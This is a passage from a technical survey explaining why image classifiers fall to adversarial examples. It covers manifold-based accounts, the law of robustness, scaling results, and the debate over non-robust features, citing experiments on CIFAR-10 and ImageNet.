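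They argue that training has two phases. The boundary first moves close to the manifold, usually quickly, and then slowly bends to put each training example on the correct side. Steep slopes perpendicular to the manifold make the second phase easier, because they let a shallow dimple produce a confident answer, but they also let a short perpendicular step reverse the answer. The attack should look like noise, as it usually does, because that step doesn't lead towards real pictures of the target class.

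On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary was already small before training, as the theorems about random networks would suggest. It fell during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated, which is consistent with the two-phase account.

Shamir and colleagues tested the predicted direction by approximating the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into a short code and rebuilds them. They split each attack into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part alone almost changed the label. The part along the manifold hardly affected the class scores, but it made visual sense. For example, in an attack that changed the label from plane to ship, this part made the grass blue.

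In the first version of the paper, the perpendicular part was 5.59 times as long as the other part on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 times as long on ImageNet. The ratios for a random direction were 4.89 and 6.48, so these figures are not decisive. Nearly all directions lead off the manifold, so almost any change is close to perpendicular.

The distances also fit the dimpled model and a randomly oriented gradient about equally well. Attacks confined to the manifold had to move an input about four to six times as far as unrestricted ones. If a network were equally sensitive in every direction, only a small part of its gradient would lie along the manifold, and confined attacks would have to move an input about 5 times as far on CIFAR-10 and 6.6 times as far on ImageNet.

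Shamir and colleagues also predict that adversarial training deepens the dimples. This makes the perpendicular route longer, so attacks on robust networks should move more along the manifold and look more like the target class. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) makes a similar prediction based on boundary tilting, conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions.

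### A proof for flat data

Melamed and colleagues proved part of this for a simple case. Their network has d inputs and one layer of m ReLU neurons, and it outputs a sum of the neurons' values, each multiplied by a fixed positive or negative weight. Training adjusts only the weights that the neurons apply to the input. The data lie exactly on a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the d directions unused. As with the black pixel, the weights in the unused directions keep their random starting values.

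If k of the m neurons are active on a given picture, the part of the input gradient in the unused directions has, with high probability, a length of at least

√( kℓ / 2md )

With half of the neurons active and most directions unused, this is about 0.5 regardless of the number of inputs. Training effectively stops once the answers are confident, so the outputs for the pictures nearest the boundary grow only as a power of log d. As d increases, the step estimated from the gradient therefore becomes very short compared with the picture, as in random networks.

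A steep slope might level off before the network's answer changes, so a second theorem proves that a misclassified input exists. It also shows that an attacker can fool the network on every picture by moving each one forwards or backwards along the same line. To find the line's direction, the attacker adds up the leftover random weights of all the neurons with negative output weights and subtracts those of the neurons with positive ones. This is the most specific prediction of the three accounts, since the attack lies entirely in unused directions and uses the same line for every picture.

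The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) · log(m²d). For pictures the size of CIFAR-10's, that allows at most eight neurons. Melamed and colleagues consider the condition a limitation of their proof technique, and the result about the gradient holds without it. A more basic difficulty is that real pictures vary slightly in most directions, so training does adjust the weights in those directions.

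The boundaries of Tanay and Griffin's classifiers tilted because the classifiers fitted noise in the data, whereas these networks are vulnerable because they keep random weights that training never changed. Smaller starting weights therefore help, as does a penalty that shrinks all the weights at every training step. In experiments with a three-layer network on digits compressed to 32 dimensions, starting with smaller weights meant that inputs had to move farther off the subspace before the network misclassified them, but it had almost no effect on attacks that stayed within the subspace.

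### Errors on the manifold

Leaving the data manifold can't be the whole cause of adversarial examples, because some attacks confined to the manifold succeed. One case is Gilmer and colleagues' experiment with concentric spheres, which also appeared under the title *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). However, a sphere in 500 dimensions is 499-dimensional, so it leaves only one direction in which to depart from the data.

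Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) looked for such errors in pictures. According to *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022), the team first searched a manifold learned by a generative network. That manifold was imperfect, so they repeated the search on images from a generator whose workings they knew. Most ordinary adversarial examples lay off the manifold, but others lay on it. They classed the ones on the manifold as generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake a network makes on new, unaltered pictures.

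*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) goes further and reports that attacks on the manifold succeeded more often than attacks off it. This result would be a serious problem for all three accounts, but the attacks on real pictures followed the manifold only approximately, so some of the successful ones may have left it.

Kindermans and Staats avoided this difficulty by generating the data themselves. Their images show a curve, and the network has to detect whether the curve crosses itself. A short list of numbers defines each curve, so an attacker who changes only those numbers never leaves the manifold, and a program can recompute the correct answer after every change. They trained a standard image network on 66 million of these images without repeating any, and it reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones.

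An attack that made barely visible changes to the pixels cut accuracy to 12.86%. Attacks on the numbers that define the curves did little damage. Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of attack, and the most effective left accuracy at 94.8%. The remaining errors were mostly on hard cases, such as curves that nearly touched themselves, where a person might also hesitate.

This is the clearest evidence that leaving the manifold matters. It also counts against overfitting as the general cause, because this network never trained on the same image twice and was still easy to fool by changing pixels. However, the task is artificial, with two classes, and it took a very large amount of data to make errors on the manifold so rare. Accuracy on unaltered images was 89.35% with about 33,000 training images and 97.95% with about 2 million. Photograph collections are much smaller relative to the variety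 of what they show, so more of the adversarial examples for networks trained on them may be ordinary generalisation errors.

Kindermans and Staats also trained a network on images with random noise added to every pixel, which thickens the manifold in all directions. This reduced the errors under pixel attack by about 90%. Ford and colleagues' formula for a flat boundary suggests why. If a network misclassifies 1% of images with noise of standard deviation 0.08, one of the levels used, its nearest errors should be about 0.19 from the original image, just beyond the attack's limit of 0.15.

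### The set of inputs that a network calls a cat

These experiments test inputs immediately around the data, whereas Salvatore and colleagues asked how far the region a network assigns to a class extends through the whole input space. They define the network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample this set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class until that probability passes 90%.

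They estimated the dimension of the resulting samples in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over different directions:

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one line, and equals the number of inputs if the variance is the same in every direction. The second method compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the next nearest. These distances become more alike as the dimension rises. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so for the networks it gives only a lower bound.

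| Network | Inputs | Participation ratio: network's class | Participation ratio: natural pictures | Neighbour method: network's class | Neighbour method: natural pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", 32×32 | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", 224×224 | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
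| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP measures how well a picture matches a caption, so for CLIP the set contains every picture whose similarity to the caption is above 0.6. This threshold is high, since natural pictures typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption and white noise scores about 0.25. The set for a caption of random letters had about the same dimension as the sets for real captions. Samples for both kinds of caption look like noise to people.

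Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class fills so much of input space that every picture is close to every class. They call the mismatch with human perception "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

If their explanation is right, networks with higher robust accuracy should have lower-dimensional classes, and those classes should be farther from a random starting point. They tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found clear correlations, which appeared again in a smaller group of ImageNet networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, far below 3,060 but still about 25 times the figure for natural pictures.

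Samples from the most robust networks still mostly look like noise. The exceptions come from the classes with the lowest dimensions. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples from the horse, dog and deer classes were recognisable animals, and these classes had participation ratios (a measure of dimension) of 140, 133 and 80. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of natural pictures only slightly better than chance.

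### Does high dimension mean high volume?

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues model a class as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a cube with D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point in the cube to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + ( max{0, √(d/6) − R} )²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. For comparison, it is 512 between two random points.

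This fall depends on the ellipsoid being very large. Its radii range from 6 to 30, although the centre of the cube is only 27.7 from a corner. If the radius is 1 in all 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives a squared distance of 468, only slightly less than the squared distance between two random points. Even a squared distance of 50 means a step of about 7, four times the longest change the standard budget of 8/255 permits.

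The participation ratio does not measure size, so shrinking a set to a thousandth of its width leaves the ratio unchanged. The ten CIFAR-10 classes can each fill at most a tenth of the cube on average, because no picture can have a probability above 90% for two classes at once.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figures of 10 to 20 describe photographs in a collection, while the networks' figures describe every input an optimiser could reach. People would also recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise added in any direction. Nobody has sampled all the images that people would recognise as a cat the way the networks' inputs were sampled.

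### What the sampler contributes

The search's starting point may explain most of the highest participation ratios. A million pictures of pure noise, before any optimisation, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 for 3,072 inputs and about 130,800 for 150,528 inputs, almost exactly the values for the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The sampler stops as soon as it reaches the class, which takes only a very short move for fragile networks, so its samples are still nearly the noise it started from. The paper's analysis of spatial frequencies is consistent with this, since samples from the standard networks have the flat spectrum of white noise.

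An appendix repeats the search for the truck class only, starting from natural pictures instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter and correlated strongly with those from noise, but the appendix gives no new estimate of dimension. Samples found by moving photographs such short distances would presumably vary in much the same way as the photographs themselves, with a participation ratio nearer 10 than 3,060.

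The sampler could also produce part of both correlations. Robust networks respond less to small changes, so the search has to travel farther and the noise loses more of its original structure. A longer distance and a lower participation ratio would then appear together even if the two classes had similar shapes. For some of the more robust networks, the search needed added noise or momentum. It failed completely for one class in each of two networks, one of them the top official RobustBench entry. According to the appendix, the search also tends to push pixel values to extremes.

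Sampling error is a smaller worry. The participation ratios of the CIFAR-10 classifiers levelled off as the number of samples approached a million. The neighbour estimates were still rising, but they ranked the networks in the same order at every sample size.

These objections don't invalidate the whole result. Almost any random noise has an input close to it that a fragile network confidently classifies as a cat. The starting noise can't explain the fall to about 250 in robust networks, because every search began with the same kind of noise. The fall shows that optimisation leads to more similar pictures in those networks, and in a few classes to recognisable ones.

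It is still unknown whether lower dimension causes robustness. Nobody trained any of the 18 networks to reduce dimension, and adversarial training could lower it and raise robust accuracy separately. One network had a robust accuracy of 43.21% although the participation ratio of its frog class was still 3,016, so a large gain in robustness doesn't require the dimension to fall in every class. Salvatore and colleagues propose reducing the dimension through new training methods. Training a network that way, without attacked pictures, would test whether the reduction itself improves robustness.

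## Do parameter count and training method make networks fragile?

Some people blame a network's fragility on having too many parameters, which let it fit chance patterns in its training data. Others blame it on having too few parameters to fit the data smoothly. A third possibility is that robust settings of the same parameters exist but training doesn't find them, in which case size is not the problem. The remedies would be smaller networks, larger networks and different training, respectively.

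### Can a network have too many parameters?

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit every label, including the wrong ones. If one cat picture in the training set is labeled "dog", the network's score for "cat" has to drop sharply around that picture, so similar pictures of cats lie close to an error.

Theory offers some support for this worry. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Hao and Zhang that overfitting can make the error under attack grow without limit. But their assumptions effectively reduce the network to a linear model. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies linear models trained for robustness with the best possible settings. More training data always reduced their errors, but no ratio of parameters to examples was best for every amount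 of data. As the ratio rose, two of the three error measures stayed about the same and the other fell.

Overfitting isn't necessary for fragility either, as the curve-detecting network of Kindermans and Staats showed.

### The universal law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that having too few parameters can force a network's output to change sharply in response to small changes in its input. Their universal law of robustness concerns the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest rate at which a function's output changes as its input changes. If a network outputs 1 on a picture, an attacker has to change the picture by a distance of at least 1/L to bring the output to 0.

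Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training labels in d dimensions, and fits them more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, so that it has memorised some of the noise. Then, up to constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

The inputs are scaled to a typical length of 1. The proof combines concentration of measure with a count of the functions available:

1. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant. Its output typically differs from its average by only about L/√d.
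2. Fix one such function in advance. To fit the noise, these small differences have to line up with n random label errors, and the probability of that is about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 input values each, so fitting its labels smoothly takes about 154 million parameters rather than 50,000.

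A CIFAR-10 network with 36 million parameters falls short of that number. The law gives √(50,000 × 3,072 / 36,000,000), or about 2. But photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness* that if the data lie on a manifold, its dimension can replace d. The table uses two estimates from the last section: the 216 directions that hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and a dimension of about 20 estimated from distances between neighbouring pictures.

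| Parameters | d = 3,072 | d = 216 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 5.1 | 1.3 | 0.41 |
| 36 million | 2.1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 316 million | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

With either of the lower dimensions, a network of 36 million parameters already has enough parameters to fit the data smoothly, so its fragility would need another explanation. Even a slope of 2 wouldn't explain much, since a network with that slope can still give the same answer after any change shorter than half the typical length of an input.

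These numbers are useful only for comparing cases, because the constants are small. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives an explicit version that multiplies the square root by at most 1/512. For the network with 36 million parameters, this version's lower bound on the slope is below 0.005.

### How far the law reaches

The factor d depends on how strongly the inputs concentrate. Bubeck and Sellke assumed concentration like that of a normal distribution. Peter shows that a weaker form of concentration gives the same bound, but only while the parameter count p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, stays below about 61 times the number of examples n. The CIFAR-10 network exceeds this limit, with 720 times as many parameters as examples. Beyond the limit, the guarantee shrinks by a factor of about √(p/n), which would reduce the table's value of 2 to less than 0.1.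 In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped the concentration assumption for bounded data and obtained √(n/p), without the d, which gives 0.04 for the same network.

The law also assumes that the parameters are not enormous. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate it. The restriction is unnecessary for two-layer networks, at least with ReLU and similar activations. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that a network with m neurons needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor, however large its weights are. The proof uses the creases where a ReLU switches on or off. Creases in different places cannot cancel each other, so huge weights cannot matter when the function's slopes are gentle.

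A classifier's Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure of fragility because rescaling all of the classifier's scores changes the constant without moving any decision boundary. Von Berg and colleagues therefore proved a version of the result for the average distance from an input to the boundary. If a classifier memorises noisy labels, that distance is at most √(p/nd), up to constants and under a concentration assumption. With as many parameters as examples, this bound is about 1/√d of an input's length, which is also roughly the distance in random untrained networks.

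These results all imply that a small model cannot be smooth, but none of them guarantees that a large one will be. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on two simplified kinds of network. One kind became as smooth as the law permits once p reached about nd, while the other remained fragile however many parameters it had.

### More data or more computation?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether the training set might be too small, whatever the size of the network. In their example, two classes have centres θ and −θ, and each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size. Each data point is its class's centre plus normally distributed noise of size σ in every coordinate, where σ is about d^(1/4) and d is the number of coordinates. The noise in any single coordinate is much larger than the signal, but there are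 so many coordinates that one training example is enough to classify new ones with 99% accuracy. The classifier uses that example as its weights, with the sign flipped if it came from the −θ class.

Robustness takes more examples, for a reason that follows from the linear argument. Averaging n examples gives weights equal to θ plus errors of about σ/√n per coordinate. On a new example the score is about d. An attacker who can change each coordinate by ε shifts it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or about εdσ/√n while the errors dominate. The classifier withstands this only if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is proportional to

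ε²√d

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can succeed with far fewer examples than this. If the number of examples is smaller by a logarithmic factor, any classifier's error under attack is close to 50%, the same as if it always gave the same answer. For a fixed ε, the extra data needed grows with √d.

The form of the data matters as much as its dimension. In the other example, every coordinate is either −1 or 1. Linear classifiers again need many more training examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to −1 or 1 doesn't, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding such a rounding step to a digit classifier made it almost as robust as the best classifiers of the time against changes of 0.1 per pixel. This result is one reason to be wary of defences tested only on digits.

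On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network from 2018 classified its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but got only 47% of attacked test images right. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so most of the overfitting was specific to robustness.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, doubted that data is the main obstacle. They argued that a gap of √d is modest and that, in general, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. If a robust classifier exists among 2ᵈ candidates, around d examples are enough to identify one. But this method tries every candidate, which takes exponential time.

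They then constructed a task in which this difficulty appears to be unavoidable. The inputs look like normally distributed noise, except in a few hidden directions where the two classes are far apart. Even in those directions, each class matches the noise on many simple statistics, so averages over the data are almost useless for finding them. A simple linear classifier can learn the task, but not robustly. A robust classifier exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to find it. Yet any method that learns from averages, including gradient descent, needs an exponential number of steps to do so.

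A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), replaced the restriction to such methods with a standard cryptographic assumption. In the new task, the robust classifier tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves. However, both tasks were designed to be hard, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs resembles them.

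### Training that passes over robust networks

Training can also fail to find a robust network on an easy task, even when one exists. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for two-layer ReLU networks attacked on their own training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the proof to new examples.

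Frei and colleagues' data form k clusters in d dimensions. The centres μⱼ have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and every example in a cluster has the same label yⱼ, either 1 or −1. A robust network can give each cluster its own neuron:

score = Σⱼ yⱼ · max(0, 4μⱼ·x/d − 2)

At the centre of a cluster, that cluster's neuron outputs 2 and the others output 0. The slope there is 4/√d, so a change to the input must have length at least √d/2 to reverse the classification.

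A linear classifier that adds all the centres together, with weights Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ/d, also classifies every centre correctly, with a score of 1 or −1. But its slope is √(k/d) because it responds to all k directions at once, so a change of length √(d/k) is enough to bring the score to 0. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, that length is 10, compared with at least 50 for the robust network.

Gradient training produces networks that behave like the linear classifier in this respect. The theorem covers training by infinitely small steps with the usual logistic loss. Once such a network fits its training data, earlier results show that it approaches a solution of this problem, or at least a point that meets the first-order conditions for one:

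minimise ‖θ‖², subject to yᵢ · f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Keeping the weights small favours sharing neurons. In the example above, one pair of ReLU neurons can implement the linear classifier with far less total weight than 100 separate neurons need. Frei and colleagues proved that every network meeting these conditions, whatever its width, classifies new examples well, and that a change of length about √(d/k) still fools it, provided both labels are common among the clusters.

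The attack moves the input along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. It therefore follows directions in which the data vary, unlike the attacks on flat data in the last section. *Feature Averaging* (2024) studied gradient descent on similar data and traced the mechanism to individual neurons, which tend to learn a weighted average of the clusters' features instead of specialising in one cluster.

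The proof by Vardi and colleagues required fewer training examples than input dimensions, so they also ran experiments with much larger training sets. The same small change still reversed nearly all the labels, and widening the network didn't affect how large a change was needed. This is fairly strong evidence that parameter count doesn't cause the fragility in tasks of this kind. But photographs, unlike the data in these tasks, don't form nearly perpendicular clusters, and no comparable theorem covers deep image networks.

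### What scaling has achieved

Adversarial training changes the objective, so the bias of ordinary training need not survive it. With that objective, both larger networks and larger collections help. In their 2024 study, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures and fitted the loss on attacked test pictures with the formula

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

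where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Better synthetic pictures changed B and E. They also changed the best way to spend computation. With good pictures, ten times the computation was best spent on a network about 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many pictures. With poor ones, it was better to enlarge the network 5.4 times and the collection only 1.9 times. Even with perfect pictures and unlimited scale, the fitted curves levelled off near 90% robust accuracy.

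Networks were often larger than they needed to be. Using these curves, the group beat the previous best robust accuracy by one point with a network a third of the size and the same training budget. The networks used to produce the curves saw almost every picture only once, so they had little chance to memorise label noise. The law of robustness applies only to networks that do memorise it, so it can't explain why size helped here.

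Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly agrees that scale helps, though much of it measures something narrower or different:

- Von Berg and colleagues found that the distance to the decision boundary rose with network width on digits and CIFAR-10, along with accuracy on new pictures.
- *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) varied the number of synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures from none to 50 million. More pictures still helped, but the networks also gained from learning to match the internal activations of the model that generated the pictures.
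- *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that errors under attack fell as the training set grew, on three image collections. Only part of the last attention layer was trainable.
- *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studied models that find documents to match a query. After adversarial training, their robustness improved smoothly with model and data size.

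*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent comparison of image models, tested 36 models against visible masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. The models had been trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a drop of 13.4 percentage points in the attacks' success rate, compared with only 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in data. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these two effects are hard to separate. Curation mattered too, as the most robust model was trained on far less data than some others, but that data was carefully selected. The study did not test small perturbations, so its results can't show how the same models would do against changes of 8 colour levels.

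*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* cites a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that adversarial training reduces robustness if it continues for too long. Zimmerli and colleagues also cite work in which larger language models were not consistently more robust.

### Changing the weights instead of the input

An attacker who can write to the memory where a network is stored can change its parameters instead of its input. This requires much more access than submitting a picture. Changing a single bit can be enough to do damage. In the common 32-bit number format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Small changes to many weights can also cause errors. Suppose that a fully connected first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W. An adversarial change δ alters the result by Wδ, and adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to the matrix has the same effect on the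 unaltered picture. Relative to W, this change is no larger than δ is relative to x, if the size of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. Every adversarial example for such a network therefore has a matching change in the weights that is at least as small in relative terms. The reverse is not true, since a network could withstand every small change to its inputs and still fail when one stored number changes. Sensitivity to the weights also has little effect on the law of robustness, because Peter's version depends on it only logarithmically.

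## What inside the network do attacks exploit?

A change to a picture can alter a network's answer only by altering its intermediate computations. One explanation is that attacks reverse non-robust features, which are real patterns in the data that predict the right class but are faint enough for a tiny change to flip. Another is that attacks exploit superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so evidence for one concept also affects the scores of others.

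### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out that a tail or a pair of ears has no special status for a classifier. It can use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1:

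- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label.
- A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push the average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

Their theoretical model has two classes with normally distributed features. As an invented example, suppose a classifier has two independent measurements of each animal. The first averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first measurement alone classifies 84% of animals correctly, and the second alone classifies 98% correctly. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average for cats divided by its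 variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40, and classifies about 99% of animals correctly.

A typical cat then scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering the second measurement by 0.125 brings the score to zero. If the classifier used only the first measurement, it would take a change of 1 to bring the score to zero, but the classifier would misclassify 16% of unaltered animals. In the model, adversarial training has the same effect as adding variance to the fragile second measurement, which lowers its weight.

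Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries also gave large weights to directions in which the data hardly vary, but their classifiers were fitting noise. Here the direction carries real information, and a classifier trained on more data would still use it.

### Two experiments with altered training data

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain such features by changing the training pictures while keeping the training procedure the same. In the first experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they recorded an adversarially trained network's activations in the last layer before the class scores. They then adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen picture until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave it the original picture's label. Features that the network did not use came from the random picture, so they no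 longer predicted the label.

They then trained an ordinary network on the rebuilt pictures and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the activations of an ordinary network.

| Training pictures | Training method | Unaltered test pictures | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
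| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the filtered pictures was partly robust, although its training included no attacks. This also held when its design differed from that of the robust network used for filtering, so the pictures did not simply encode the robust network's weights. But the new network lost much of the robustness, and at the larger budget it kept less than a third of the original network's robust accuracy.

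The second experiment kept the non-robust features and made everything else misleading:

1. Take a training picture, say of a cat, and choose a wrong class, say deer.
2. Attack an ordinary network within a small ℓ2 budget until it answers "deer". A person still sees a cat.
3. Add the altered picture to a new training set with the label "deer".
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

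Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. The group chose the labels either at random or by replacing each class with the next one in the list. They used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, on original pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

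Guessing would score about 10%. If the attacks had only exploited quirks of the first network, a second network could not have learned anything useful for real photographs from them. The test is harder under the fixed rule, because every picture labelled "deer" shows a cat. A network that learned from the visible content would call every unaltered cat a deer and score close to zero.

### The 2019 debate

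The online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper together with replies. In the comment that bears most directly on the cause, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that carry no useful feature. He trained ten extra networks and looked for a change that would make one target network give the wrong class while the other ten, on average, still gave the right one:

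minimise over x′: L(f; x′, wrong class) + average over i of L(fᵢ; x′, right class)

Here f is the target network and the fᵢ are the extra ones. A pattern that really predicts the wrong class should affect all the networks, so the second term discourages changes that use such a pattern. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these attacks and with ordinary PGD.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | Trained on the attacks: correct class | Trained on the attacks: next class |
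|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns show how the new network classified unaltered test pictures. After training on Nakkiran's attacks, it assigned most of these pictures to the next class in the list, as expected if it had learned only from the visible content. His attacks fooled the target network almost as reliably as PGD did within the same budgets, so a network can make many errors that no useful pattern explains.

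Nakkiran also designed a task in which the data have no fragile pattern to exploit. Each picture is all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel were then enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

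His third objection was to the definition of non-robust features. Anyone can modify a robust feature so that it behaves wildly on inputs that never occur in the data. The new feature agrees with the old one on every natural picture but is non-robust. By this definition, every dataset has non-robust features, so we learn nothing about the data by finding some.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs, and said they had never meant to claim otherwise. They argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because attackers could still reverse useful features. They also noted that Nakkiran's attacks neither transfer nor teach a new network anything useful, which fits their view that shared non-robust features cause transfer. The theoretical definition does allow modified features of the kind Nakkiran describes,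 but these could not have produced the experimental results. Only the useless part of such a feature would change under attack, and a network trained on that part would fail on real pictures.

Engstrom and colleagues also argued that PGD does more than leak a trace of the wrong class into each picture. In their next-class experiment, the new network followed the hidden pattern more often than the visible content. Nakkiran's PGD results only partly support this. Under the ℓ2 attack, the network followed the hidden pattern more often, by 33.2% to 27.3%, but under the ℓ∞ attack it followed the visible content more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%.

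Gabriel Goh raised a problem with the random labels. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. Random labels are unrelated to the feature before the attack, but afterwards the feature is slightly higher on average when the label is "cat", and a new network could learn from that difference. The 63.3% in the random experiment may therefore come partly from robust features. The next-class experiment avoids the problem because a shift of 0.1 can't turn −1 into a positive number, so its 43.7% is better evidence.

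Eric Wallace suggested in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the second network may simply copy the first. Networks can also learn something from unattacked pictures that another network has mislabelled, because the mistakes reveal how that network classifies. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the two networks can have different designs, so the second must be copying features rather than weights. A network trained on those features classifies real pictures well only if the features are useful. Nakkiran's attacked pictures support this reply, because the first network also gave them their assigned labels, but the second network learned nothing useful from them.

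### Do the features help with other kinds of training?

Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only for networks trained on labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also tested three methods that learn from pictures without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar activations for two altered versions of the same picture. Masked-image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise.

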